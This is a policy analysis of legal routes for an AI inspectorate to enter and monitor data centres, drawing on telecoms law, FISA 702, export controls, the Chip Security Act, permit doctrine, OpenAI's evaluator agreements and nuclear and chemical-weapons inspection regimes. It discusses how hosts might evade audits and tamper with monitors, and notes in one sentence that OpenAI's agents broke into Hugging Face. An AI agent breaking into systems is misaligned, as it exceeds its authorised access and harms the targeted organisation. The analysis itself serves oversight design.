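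A telecoms company sometimes needs to survey a building to find out whether it is suitable. The University of London refused to let Cornerstone survey a roof, and argued that the tribunal had no power to order access for a survey alone. Etherton, Lewison and Arnold (2019) rejected the university's appeal in *UoL v Cornerstone Telecoms*. An AI inspectorate would also need compelled access for surveys, because it cannot specify network taps or cameras before its engineers have seen the data hall.

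The tribunal can impose an agreement only if the case passes a two-part test:

1. Money can adequately compensate for the prejudice (the harm) that the order would cause the recipient.
2. The likely public benefit outweighs that prejudice.

On the second part, the tribunal must take account of the public interest in a choice of high-quality communications services. Parliament has already decided that the purpose is valuable, so an owner cannot win just by objecting to masts. The prejudice must be "very high indeed" to outweigh the benefit, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FAQS on the Electronic Communications Code*, quoting the Upper Tribunal (Lands Chamber) in *Cornerstone Telecommunications Infrastructure Limited v University of the Arts London* (2020).

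A case that passes the test still fails if the recipient intends to redevelop the land, or neighbouring land, and could not reasonably do so with the equipment there. A minister can also stop an order by certifying that it would be likely to prejudice national security, defence or law enforcement.

If the tribunal makes an order, it also sets the terms of the agreement. In the University of the Arts case, the disputed terms included access, upgrades, equipment sharing, electricity supplies, compensation and exclusion zones. The agreement must specify how long the right lasts, and the tribunal must consider whether the recipient should be able to have the equipment moved. The agreement normally continues after its stated term. To end it, an owner must give at least 18 months' notice and rely on one of four grounds, such as a substantial breach or redevelopment.

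### Interim rights and payment

A telecoms company that cannot wait for a full hearing can ask for interim rights. It needs only a good arguable case that it would pass the two-part test, and in urgent cases the tribunal can make the order before the 28 days end. The order lasts for a set period or until a specified event. If the company has not won a full order by then, the owner can require it to remove the equipment. A separate rule on temporary rights can keep existing equipment running while the parties dispute its future.

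The owner can receive two kinds of payment. The first is the market value of its agreement, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The tribunal must assume that the right has nothing to do with a communications network and that the buyer could choose another site, so an owner cannot charge extra for having the only suitable roof. The second is compensation for loss or damage, which the tribunal can order at any time after it imposes the agreement. The first payment is optional for an interim order.

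Compensation can come later, so a disagreement about damage doesn't have to delay the installation. An AI statute could copy this arrangement. A similar rule on price would change little in the United States, where compensation for a taking already excludes what the government gains.

### Tenants, landlords and people who do not reply

Under the Code, only the occupier of a leased property can grant a right over it. If the occupier is a tenant, the right also binds anyone who later takes over its lease or later sublets from it. But TLT's *The Electronic Communications Code* warns that a tenant can grant rights only over its own interest, so the freeholder, who owns the property outright, is not automatically bound. The telecoms company can ask the freeholder to agree or seek a second order binding the freeholder.

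At the campus, this would mean one order requiring the tenant to grant space in its hall and another binding the landlord to that grant. Without the second order, the right might end with the tenant's lease. An AI statute could let the tribunal bind both parties in one hearing.

Since December 2022, England and Wales have had a special procedure for some owners who never answer. It applies when a tenant in a block of flats asks for a service and the landlord ignores the telecoms company's request. The company sends two warnings and a final notice, with minimum gaps between them, and can apply to the tribunal about six weeks after the first request. The tribunal can then impose standard terms for up to 18 months. The landlord can claim compensation for any loss.

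Any written reply, even a bare acknowledgement, ends this procedure, and the company then has to negotiate or use the ordinary route. The rule makes sense for landlords who have moved away or do not open their post, but a hostile host could stop the process with a one-line email.

Parliament approved a wider version in section 67 of the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*. Boodle Hatfield explains that it would cover equipment under or over land without buildings, but not on it, after a request and three warnings. It was still not in the Code in January 2026. In April a minister told Parliament that the government would confirm timelines for the Act's remaining provisions "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2026).

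Neither procedure would help with a typical data centre, because it is not a block of flats or open land. The ordinary route would still work, since it is available 28 days after the notice whether or not the recipient has replied. An AI statute probably does not need a separate procedure for recipients who do not reply, as long as the notice period keeps running without a reply.

### What the Code can teach an AI statute

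The most useful lesson is that a tribunal can decide in one case whether to grant access, on what practical terms and for what payment. The Code also helps keep equipment in place, because the telecoms company does not normally have to start again when the building is sold or an agreed term ends. Monitoring hardware would need the same protection. Notices with complete terms would also help, because a host could check the rack space, power and cabling before objecting.

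The comparison is weakest on motive. A landlord may dislike the rent or the workmen, but it has little reason to tamper with a rooftop mast that doesn't monitor it, whereas a hostile AI host has much to gain from tampering with monitoring equipment. A telecoms company can also often find another roof, while an inspectorate has to monitor the site where the chips are. An owner's refusal is therefore usually a commercial inconvenience under the Code, but could defeat the purpose of an AI statute.

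The two-part test would also need rewriting. Money can cover lost floor space but may not compensate a company whose model leaks to a competitor, so a host could argue that almost any network tap fails the first part. That part should instead be whether limits on the data collected can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second part should compare the remaining harm with the public benefit. Parliament or Congress would have to define that benefit, because the existing one, a choice of communications services, is irrelevant to AI monitoring.

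Copying the redevelopment rule would be dangerous. Operators refit their halls whenever they change cooling systems or replace servers, so a host would nearly always have building plans to show. Moving the device during the work, at the host's request and under an inspector's supervision, would be better than refusing the order.

Upgrades need tighter control as well. The Code lets telecoms companies upgrade equipment if the change has little effect on its appearance and places no additional burden on the other party, such as loss, expense or interference with the use of the land. A software change that made a power meter record far more detail would cost the host nothing and leave the meter looking the same, so it might pass this test. An AI statute should treat the collection of new data as a burden that needs fresh approval.

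### The US surveillance law that reaches anyone with access

Unlike AB 1577, US surveillance law can place duties on many parties at the same site. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government compel certain companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. They must provide the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed. Until 2024, the section covered only telecoms carriers, providers of computing or storage services, and other communication service providers with access to the communications themselves.

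An unnamed company argued that it fell outside this definition. The court that supervises the programme agreed in 2022, and a review court upheld the ruling in 2023. In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not commercial landlords. Charlie Savage of the New York Times reported that the dispute had involved a data centre, which explains why people described data-centre landlords as the amendment's target. The government has not publicly identified the company.

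Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden objected that the new wording could cover almost anyone who could reach a cable or server, including cleaners and security guards. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of company in the court case. This was a weak safeguard, because the type was classified and a later administration could change the policy.

The 2024 act extended section 702 only to April 2026. The law's transition rules let surveillance that the court had already authorised continue until the authorisation expired, which can take up to a year, so some existing duties could continue past that date. Whether the wider definition is still current law depends on what Congress has enacted since April 2026.

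The amendment shows that legislators can impose duties on a landlord that owns no servers and reads no data. It also shows the drawback of defining the duty-holder by access alone, since that definition could cover a night guard who has physical access to thousands of chips but no authority over them. An AI monitoring statute could prohibit everyone with access from obstructing an inspection, but require only the companies that control the servers and records to open or provide them.

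### The co-tenant without AI chips

Inspecting a colocation site could also disrupt companies that have no AI chips but keep equipment in the same room. Data-centre customers can include hospitals, banks and fire services, and one building may have hundreds of tenants. Boender, Torres and colleagues (2026) made this point in *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an industry letter opposing California's reporting law. They had an interest in emphasising the risks, but the possibility of disrupting a hospital is real enough to affect how inspectors work.

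The co-tenant's own contract offers little protection. Suppose a co-tenant rents 10 kilowatts at $180 per kilowatt per month, and its contract credits it 10% of the month's rent when an installation cuts its power. The co-tenant would receive $180, even if the outage stopped a bank's payments, and might receive nothing if the contract excuses interruptions that the law requires. A statute should therefore let co-tenants claim compensation directly from the government for damage that an inspection causes.

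A useful rule in the Code requires the tribunal to include terms that minimise loss and damage to anyone who occupies the land, owns an interest in it or is on it from time to time, whether or not they are party to the agreement. In a shared hall, such terms could keep taps inside the AI customer's cage, have electricians work on one power feed at a time and mask the parts of a camera's view that show other cages. Co-tenants should also get notice of planned work and a chance to propose changes, but not a veto. Surprise inspections rule out advance notice, so they would have to rely on standard precautions.

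Co-tenants' confidentiality needs separate protection. If a bank shares the site, cameras could record its engineers, and a meter on a shared circuit could reveal when its computers are busy. AB 1577 prohibits the energy commission and local agencies from disclosing information in a way that reveals a particular customer's energy use. An AI statute should also prohibit inspectors from keeping data about co-tenants that they do not need.

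Inspectors cannot take a co-tenant's word that it has no AI chips, because a hostile host could put some in a cage rented by a shell company. They can often check the cage's power use without opening it. The campus's chips draw 1.4 kilowatts each, so a cage that never draws more than 10 kilowatts can run at most seven of them at once. If a cage's meter shows 500 kilowatts, the inspectorate has a reason to ask a court for permission to look inside.

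## Access as a condition of a licence, a sale or a power connection

A government can avoid many of these disputes by getting the host to agree to access in advance, in return for something it needs, such as chips, a licence or electricity. If the host later refuses entry, the government or the supplier can stop providing it, so nobody has to enter by force, although this threat works best before delivery.

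### End-use checks

An end-use check abroad needs the consent of the host country as well as the company. International law bars a state's officials from carrying out inspections in another country without that country's agreement, even if the building's owner would admit them.

In a pre-licence check, an official from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visits the prospective buyer to find out whether it is a real business that could use the goods as stated and keep them secure. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its staff attend them, so the bureau cannot visit unannounced.

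A government could once shield a company from the checks by never scheduling one. In October 2022 the bureau announced a policy with two 60-day deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after the bureau requests it, the bureau starts adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, exporters cannot use licence exceptions for it and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. If the government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, the bureau starts moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters usually need a licence to supply companies on that list, and the bureau often refuses to grant one.

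The policy had some early success with China. In December 2022 the bureau took about 25 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after China allowed checks, but moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had prevented them. The threat probably works only on governments that still want to trade, since many Chinese companies had business to lose, whereas Russia was already under heavy sanctions.

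The deadlines apply when a government blocks access. If the company turns officials away, the bureau can list it without waiting. The policy can punish a willing company for its government's refusal, though this gives the company a reason to lobby its government. The deadlines come from a memorandum, which a later administration can change without asking Congress, so current practice may differ.

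Suppose the 100 MW campus were in Malaysia. If it replaced its 71,000 chips every four years, it would need about 17,750 new ones a year, so losing access to US chips would hurt it. But it could receive about 5,800 new chips during the 120 days that the two steps take, and its installed chips would keep running whichever list the company was on.

### An inspection programme for data centres, now withdrawn

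In 2024 the United States created a programme that offered overseas data centres faster deliveries in exchange for access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let data centres in specified countries apply for approval in advance, so exporters would not need a separate licence for each shipment. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed applicants.

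In return, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, a data centre might have to admit US officials to check that it was meeting its conditions. The conditions could include new physical and digital security, and a ban on access by anyone working for certain listed organisations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the programme might also involve assurances from the host country's government. The programme would then have obtained consent from both the company and the state.

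This is the closest precedent for inspections of AI data centres as a condition of supply, but the bureau abolished the data-centre version in November 2026. National Law Review notes that the general programme for approved buyers remains. Its criteria include whether an applicant agrees to on-site reviews, so the bureau could offer a similar bargain again without creating a new kind of licence.

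### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the 19 November rule on overseas data centres that rent computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. Neither its summary nor the law firms' accounts of it mention a right for US officials to enter a data centre.

But the rule pressures data centres to disclose information about their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that when a data centre's silence about its customers raises a red flag, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The government does not have to prove anything about the customers, and a host that wants chips has to answer its supplier's questions. A future rule could apply a similar presumption when a data centre refuses an inspection, such as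 a chip count.

The questions also cover companies that don't rent from the data centre directly. A Singaporean customer that trains models for a Chinese company can trigger the licence requirement too. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the requirement, because the bureau adds up computing across data centres that operate as a single pool. An inspector who saw only one building could not check that total.

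The rule also puts pressure on governments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. When the bureau reviews an application, it considers how well the country cooperates on export enforcement, according to National Law Review. Malaysia would have a reason to let US officials into the campus, because blocking them could affect licences for every other data centre in the country. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

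Suppliers that use the exemption for US-owned recipients must file monthly reports stating the product, quantity, destination and parties to each transaction. Inspectors could use these reports to spot when a host has left chips off its inventory. If the reports showed deliveries of 71,000 chips and the host listed 65,000, inspectors would know before the visit to ask about the other 6,000.

A data centre that was already providing restricted customers with more than the threshold has a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence it needs to continue. The penalty in the rule is "future export restrictions", which again matters only if the host wants more chips. The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

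### Liability that pushes hosts to inspect one another

The rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Before the rule appeared, an advisory published by Mondaq (2026) had already warned that even foreign operators may be liable for restricted chips that tenants or subtenants bring into their buildings. Most export-control violations do not require proof of intent, and civil penalties can reach about $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher.

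Suppose a tenant at the Malaysian campus rents 750 chips to a restricted customer without a licence. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips are worth $22.5 million, so the civil penalty could reach $45 million. An operator facing even a small chance of paying this penalty would want to know who uses the servers in each locked cage.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre owners to ban restricted uses in their contracts and reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also suggests that lenders add export compliance to their loan terms. Owners who follow this advice will gain rights to examine tenants' records, and perhaps their halls, without any new law on inspections. An inspectorate could ask for the results of an audit or require the owner to carry one out.

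An operator's audit is a poor replacement for the inspectorate's own. The operator wants to keep collecting rent from the tenant, which may be its largest customer. The audit clause would probably cover customer lists more readily than network traffic, since the operator needs only the lists to protect itself.

The bureau's legal authority for the rule is also uncertain. It used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau can impose everything in the rule without it. US export law exempts much of the bureau's work from ordinary court review, so the rule would be difficult to challenge. Congress may also settle the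 matter through the AI Overwatch Act, a chip export bill that Eastland reports has provisions on Chinese companies' remote use of overseas data centres.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could make visits, which the bureau now arranges case by case, a standing condition of export. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been illegally diverted. The House committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, applies the term to software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The Commerce Department's options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination" and location checks using timed messages.

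An exporter could promise yearly audits only if its customer agreed to admit the auditors, so the exporter's duty would reach a foreign host through the terms of sale. If the auditors were US officials, the host country would also have to consent, as it does for an end-use check. Private auditors working for the exporter would usually need only the host's permission, although some countries restrict that kind of investigation too. Private audits would therefore be easier to arrange, but the exporter would be paying auditors to find problems with its own customers.

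The committee's version of the bill gives the department more time than the first draft of May 2025 did. The last column assumes that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 draft | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a first security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
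| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The department could move faster than these upper limits. By December 2030, a host on a four-year replacement cycle would have replaced nearly every chip it runs today. The second row may matter most for monitoring hardware, because the reports would have to cover attempts to disable or deceive a mechanism. A host that broke a seal could then cause trouble for its supplier as well as itself.

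Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, which would let a host remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The word allows random dates but does not require them. A predictable date would help a host that rents chips to a forbidden customer, because the host could disconnect that customer for the week. It would be less useful to a host that has sold chips to smugglers and cannot easily get them back for one day. Even a scheduled count could expose that loss, unless the host borrowed servers or faked them. The department could prevent much of this evasion by fixing the number of audits each year and choosing the dates at random.

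The other main objection, from Nvidia's industry group, is that Congress would be ordering something that does not work. The committee's text partly addresses this by requiring verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Audits also make the objection less persuasive, because counting goods in warehouses is a long-established practice. However, the text's flexibility means the department could choose the least demanding option and still comply.

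The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory, because the records could later help to verify a treaty. Without a central record, an inspectorate would have to assemble one from suppliers' sales data and rely on resellers having kept track of the chips they sold.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders cleared the Act for the final bill in early December. They had not yet published the text, but Eastland's sources said it had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the White House often seeks changes at this stage.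 In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got another chip bill removed from the defence package.

### Power connections

Export conditions do not cover a US campus that buys its chips domestically, but that campus still needs electricity. Texas has shown how a state can require equipment as a condition of supplying power. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers on the state's main grid that generally need at least 75 megawatts, so it would cover the 100 MW campus.

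For large customers in Texas that connect after 31 December 2025, the utility must have a procedure for cutting their power when the grid operator orders emergency outages, and must install any equipment this requires before they connect. The grid operator can also tell certain customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their demand during an emergency. Applicants must disclose their backup generators and any similar connection requests elsewhere in the state that could change their plans. The state's Public Utility Commission sets the detailed requirements.

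Senate Bill 6 concerns grid reliability and gives nobody the right to count AI chips, but it is a useful model because the utility installs its equipment before supplying power. A host that refuses the equipment therefore cannot run its data centre. An AI statute could similarly require meters on each hall and a locked room for the inspectorate before the utility turns on the power.

Cutting the power is a much cruder sanction than withholding chips. It would shut down the servers of other tenants, such as hospitals and banks, along with those of the AI tenant, and might damage equipment if cooling stopped suddenly. Separate switches for each hall would limit the harm but would be harder to justify as grid equipment. The Texas duty to install disconnection equipment covers new connections, so it does little about campuses that were already connected.

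Making access a condition of a grid connection may also become less effective as data centres build their own power stations, one of the options in the federal law of 3 December. If a campus can run without the grid, a threat to disconnect it would have little force. The government could attach conditions to permits for the power station or its gas pipeline instead, but those permits would involve other agencies with other purposes.

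### How far a US permit condition can go

US constitutional law limits what a government can demand in exchange for a permit. *Cedar Point*, the case about union organisers on farms, took its exception for permit conditions from earlier land-use cases.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a family replace a small beach house with a larger one only if they let the public walk across their strip of beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court ruled for the family because a permit condition must serve the purpose given for restricting the building (the "essential nexus" requirement), and letting people already on the beach walk along it did nothing for people on the road. The commission could have required a lower house, or even a public viewing spot on the property, because either would have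 helped preserve the view.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also limited how much a government can demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing and electrical supply shop in Oregon. The city demanded land along a creek for a public greenway and another strip for a cycle path. Both had some connection with the flooding and traffic that a bigger shop might cause. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic, not that it would probably do so. The Court required a finding, specific to the project, that the demand was roughly proportional to the project's effects.

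These limits still apply when a legislature puts the condition in a statute. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged George Sheetz $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a prefabricated home on his land. The state courts upheld the fee because the county had set it by general legislation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, but did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of properties needs the same individual calculation as a demand on one owner. A law requiring the same monitoring device at every large data centre would raise that question.

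The table applies the two requirements to a grid connection and to a hypothetical federal licence for training large AI models. The entries are predictions, because no US court has decided such a case.

| Condition | Grid connection | AI training licence |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the main supply | Closely related | Closely related |
| Switch for emergency disconnection | Closely related | Related if the licence allows shutdown orders |
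| Yearly chip count | Weakly related, perhaps through demand forecasts | Closely related |
| Taps on every link between chips | Apparently unrelated | Related, but perhaps disproportionate |
| Copies of customers' models | Apparently unrelated | Related, but hard to justify as a routine demand |

Making a power connection conditional on monitoring hardware works well for meters but poorly for most other devices. Congress would do better to create a licence whose purpose is AI safety or security and attach the other conditions to that. The licence would need requirements beyond a duty to admit inspectors, because a court might otherwise treat it as a pretext. Even with a genuine licence, inspectors might still need warrants. In the Kansas kennel case, the judge struck down a rule that treated a licence as consent to searches.

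It is unclear whether courts would apply the land-use cases to electricity. If a private utility adopted a monitoring condition on its own initiative, the Constitution might not apply. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a privately owned utility was not acting for the state when it cut off a customer, even though the state regulated it heavily. If a statute ordered the utility to impose the condition, the host could argue that the demand came from the government.

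Foreign hosts have much less protection under US law. In 2020, in a dispute over funding for overseas health groups, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The bureau could therefore ask more of a data centre in Malaysia than Congress could easily ask of a similar one in Texas. The Malaysian host would have to rely on Malaysian law or buy chips from another supplier.

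### What a willing host agrees to

Some access is voluntary, with no licence or sale at stake. A recent example involves inspecting AI models rather than data centres. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones found the terms much narrower than Altman's promise.

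Apollo is due to work inside OpenAI for four months. But OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI often also approves the individual members of the evaluation teams. Goodfire's agreement provides for "deep access" but does not define it.

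The narrowing is clearest in METR's terms, because METR had already published the access it wanted. In October it proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Mother Jones has an interest here because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI gives a more favourable account in its announcement but does not appear to have answered its critics directly. The company says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. OpenAI describes the agreements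 as a first phase, with longer placements to follow, and says that only some investigations need sustained work on site.

That reply is partly reasonable, because someone reviewing a test method may not need the source code for a whole training system, and a company has good reasons to limit who can copy its models. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges what each evaluation needs. An assessor that disagrees can decline the work or complain publicly, but it could lose access later for doing either.

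OpenAI has also had some control over what an evaluator published. METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. The review was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR disclosed this at the top of its post and still made 17 recommendations, so a limited review can be worth having. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging account.

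A willing host can also limit the time allowed on site. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site, initially for two days and eventually for six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. At the campus, six days would be enough for two inspectors to check 300 servers, but far too little time to tap 71,000 links.

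The comparison with data centres is imperfect, because an evaluator at OpenAI needs explanations from staff, whereas an inspector counting chips can learn a lot by looking. Still, a data-centre host could ask for almost identical terms. It could ask to approve each inspector, choose which technicians answer questions and close the spare-parts store for security reasons. Each request might sound sensible, but together they would let the host decide what the inspectors find. A voluntary agreement for the campus should therefore let the inspectorate choose its own staff and what they sample, and give an outside arbiter the final say when the host claims that something is too sensitive to show.

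## Access under a treaty

A treaty could settle in advance many of the questions that OpenAI's outside evaluators had to negotiate, such as who inspects, how soon they get in and who decides what is too secret to show. But a treaty binds states, so even if the United States promised to admit foreign inspectors to the 100 MW campus, the tenant could lawfully keep its halls locked until Congress authorised someone to open them.

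The state agrees by treaty to admit inspectors, and its legislature gives officials the power to bring them onto private property. When the inspectors ask to see a site, the officials notify the host and seek its consent. If the host refuses, the officials ask a judge for a warrant.

In the United States, a treaty on access to data centres would usually need a statute to implement it. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is not enforceable as domestic law unless its terms take effect on their own or Congress passes a statute to carry it out. The Court also decided in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot remove constitutional rights, so the government could not use one to avoid the Fourth Amendment.

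These steps can take more than ten years. The United States signed an agreement on wider nuclear inspections in June 1998. In April 2002, the State Department recommended sending it to the Senate (*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2002). The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing statute in 2006, and the agreement took effect in January 2009. An AI treaty that required inspections within months would have to come with a draft statute.

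### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors originally focused on material that states had declared. After they discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that adopt the protocol must declare much more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors broader access, according to Iran Watch.

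The protocol calls these extra visits "complementary access". The IAEA must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but only two hours' for a place on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances. The notice goes to the government, so the host learns of the visit later and has less time to prepare.

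The IAEA can ask to see any location in the country, but what its inspectors are allowed to do depends on the location. On a nuclear site they can look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals. At a location the state has not declared, they start by taking environmental samples, such as dust from surfaces. They can look around and measure radiation there only if the samples do not resolve the IAEA's question about the location. If the state cannot give access to such a location, it must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means.

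This restraint works because nuclear activity leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Computing leaves no comparable trace, and once a host has deleted the logs and the model, a chip used in a forbidden training run looks like any other. An AI inspectorate that could only take samples at an undeclared site would learn almost nothing, so it would need the authority to count chips and read records from the start.

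The rules on installing equipment are more restrictive than the rules on entry. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, from the early 1970s, inspectors can apply seals and install their own measuring and surveillance equipment only if the state has agreed in a supplementary document. The Additional Protocol also requires the state to let the devices send data to the agency, including when no inspector is present. The IAEA has used these powers widely, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

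Negotiating equipment site by site would be slow, and AI chips would go unmonitored during each delay. A treaty could instead list standard devices that every large site must accept, leaving only their positions to be negotiated.

Under an older set of IAEA rules, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency reviews the design of a nuclear plant as early as possible, solely to make sure that inspectors will be able to do their work there. A similar review of a data centre's plans would spare the host a later retrofit.

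The other provision, which bars IAEA inspectors from operating a plant or directing its staff to carry out a particular operation, would need changing. It is sensible at a reactor, where a mistake could be dangerous, but in a data centre it would stop inspectors from making a server perform a calculation, which is one of the best ways to test whether it is a dummy.

### Chemical weapons challenge inspections

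The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can take several days to let them in.

| Deadline, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What happens |
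|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW has told the state which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The state has started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state has proposed a different boundary, if it rejects the requested one |
| 36 hours after | The state has brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The state has let the team inside |

The long gap before the last deadline gives the two sides up to 72 hours to negotiate the boundary. Meanwhile, inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. These checks work better for bulky chemical equipment than for AI chips, since an employee could carry out a chip module in a bag. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

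The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. The high threshold makes it hard for a state to block an inspection through its allies on the council.

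No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute this to politics, since states avoid accusing a violator with a powerful patron. This is probably part of the reason, but it does not explain why nobody has challenged a state without such a patron. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. When governments accused Syria of using chemical weapons, the OPCW investigated through special missions instead.

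An AI treaty that relied mainly on challenge inspections would depend on a procedure that has never had a real test. No real case has shown whether a state would grant access after 108 hours. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, even if nobody uses it.

### How US law lets the inspectors in

The United States has passed a statute for each regime. Both statutes require officials to ask the host for consent, and both let the host refuse for any reason or none. The statutes differ in the warrants they require.

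| | Nuclear inspections (2006 statute) | Chemical weapons inspections (1998 statute) |
|---|---|---|
| If the host refuses a routine or complementary visit | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| If the host refuses a challenge inspection | Not applicable | Criminal search warrant, based on probable cause |
| National security | No inspection of military or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance | The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security |

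The nuclear statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires written notice to the "owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge" as soon as possible after the IAEA's request arrives. If officials cannot deliver the notice, they may post it prominently at the site. They can apply for a warrant without the host present. To get one, they must either present specific evidence that the site's declarations are wrong or show that the inspectors chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. For two-hour visits, the statute lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment allows.

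If officials prepared the application in advance, this procedure could fit into 24 hours at the campus. If a request arrived at 9 a.m., they could notify the tenant by noon, wait until 5 p.m. for an answer and have a judge's signature that evening. They should also notify each party that controls a hall, because a landlord may not be able to consent for its tenant. The word "or" in the nuclear statute does appear to let them notify only the landlord.

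The chemical weapons statute would be a poor model for surprise AI inspections because much of the evidence for probable cause is likely to come from another country's spies, who may not want an American judge to see it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give the greatest possible access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches, so a US warrant requirement is compatible with the treaty. But if the judge refuses the warrant, the inspectors may have to settle for other evidence.

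The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to reconcile with the convention, which lets a state protect secrets during an inspection but not turn the inspectors away. The power also gives other states an excuse to pass similar laws. Under an AI treaty, governments would be tempted to use such a power because they increasingly regard AI data centres as national security assets.

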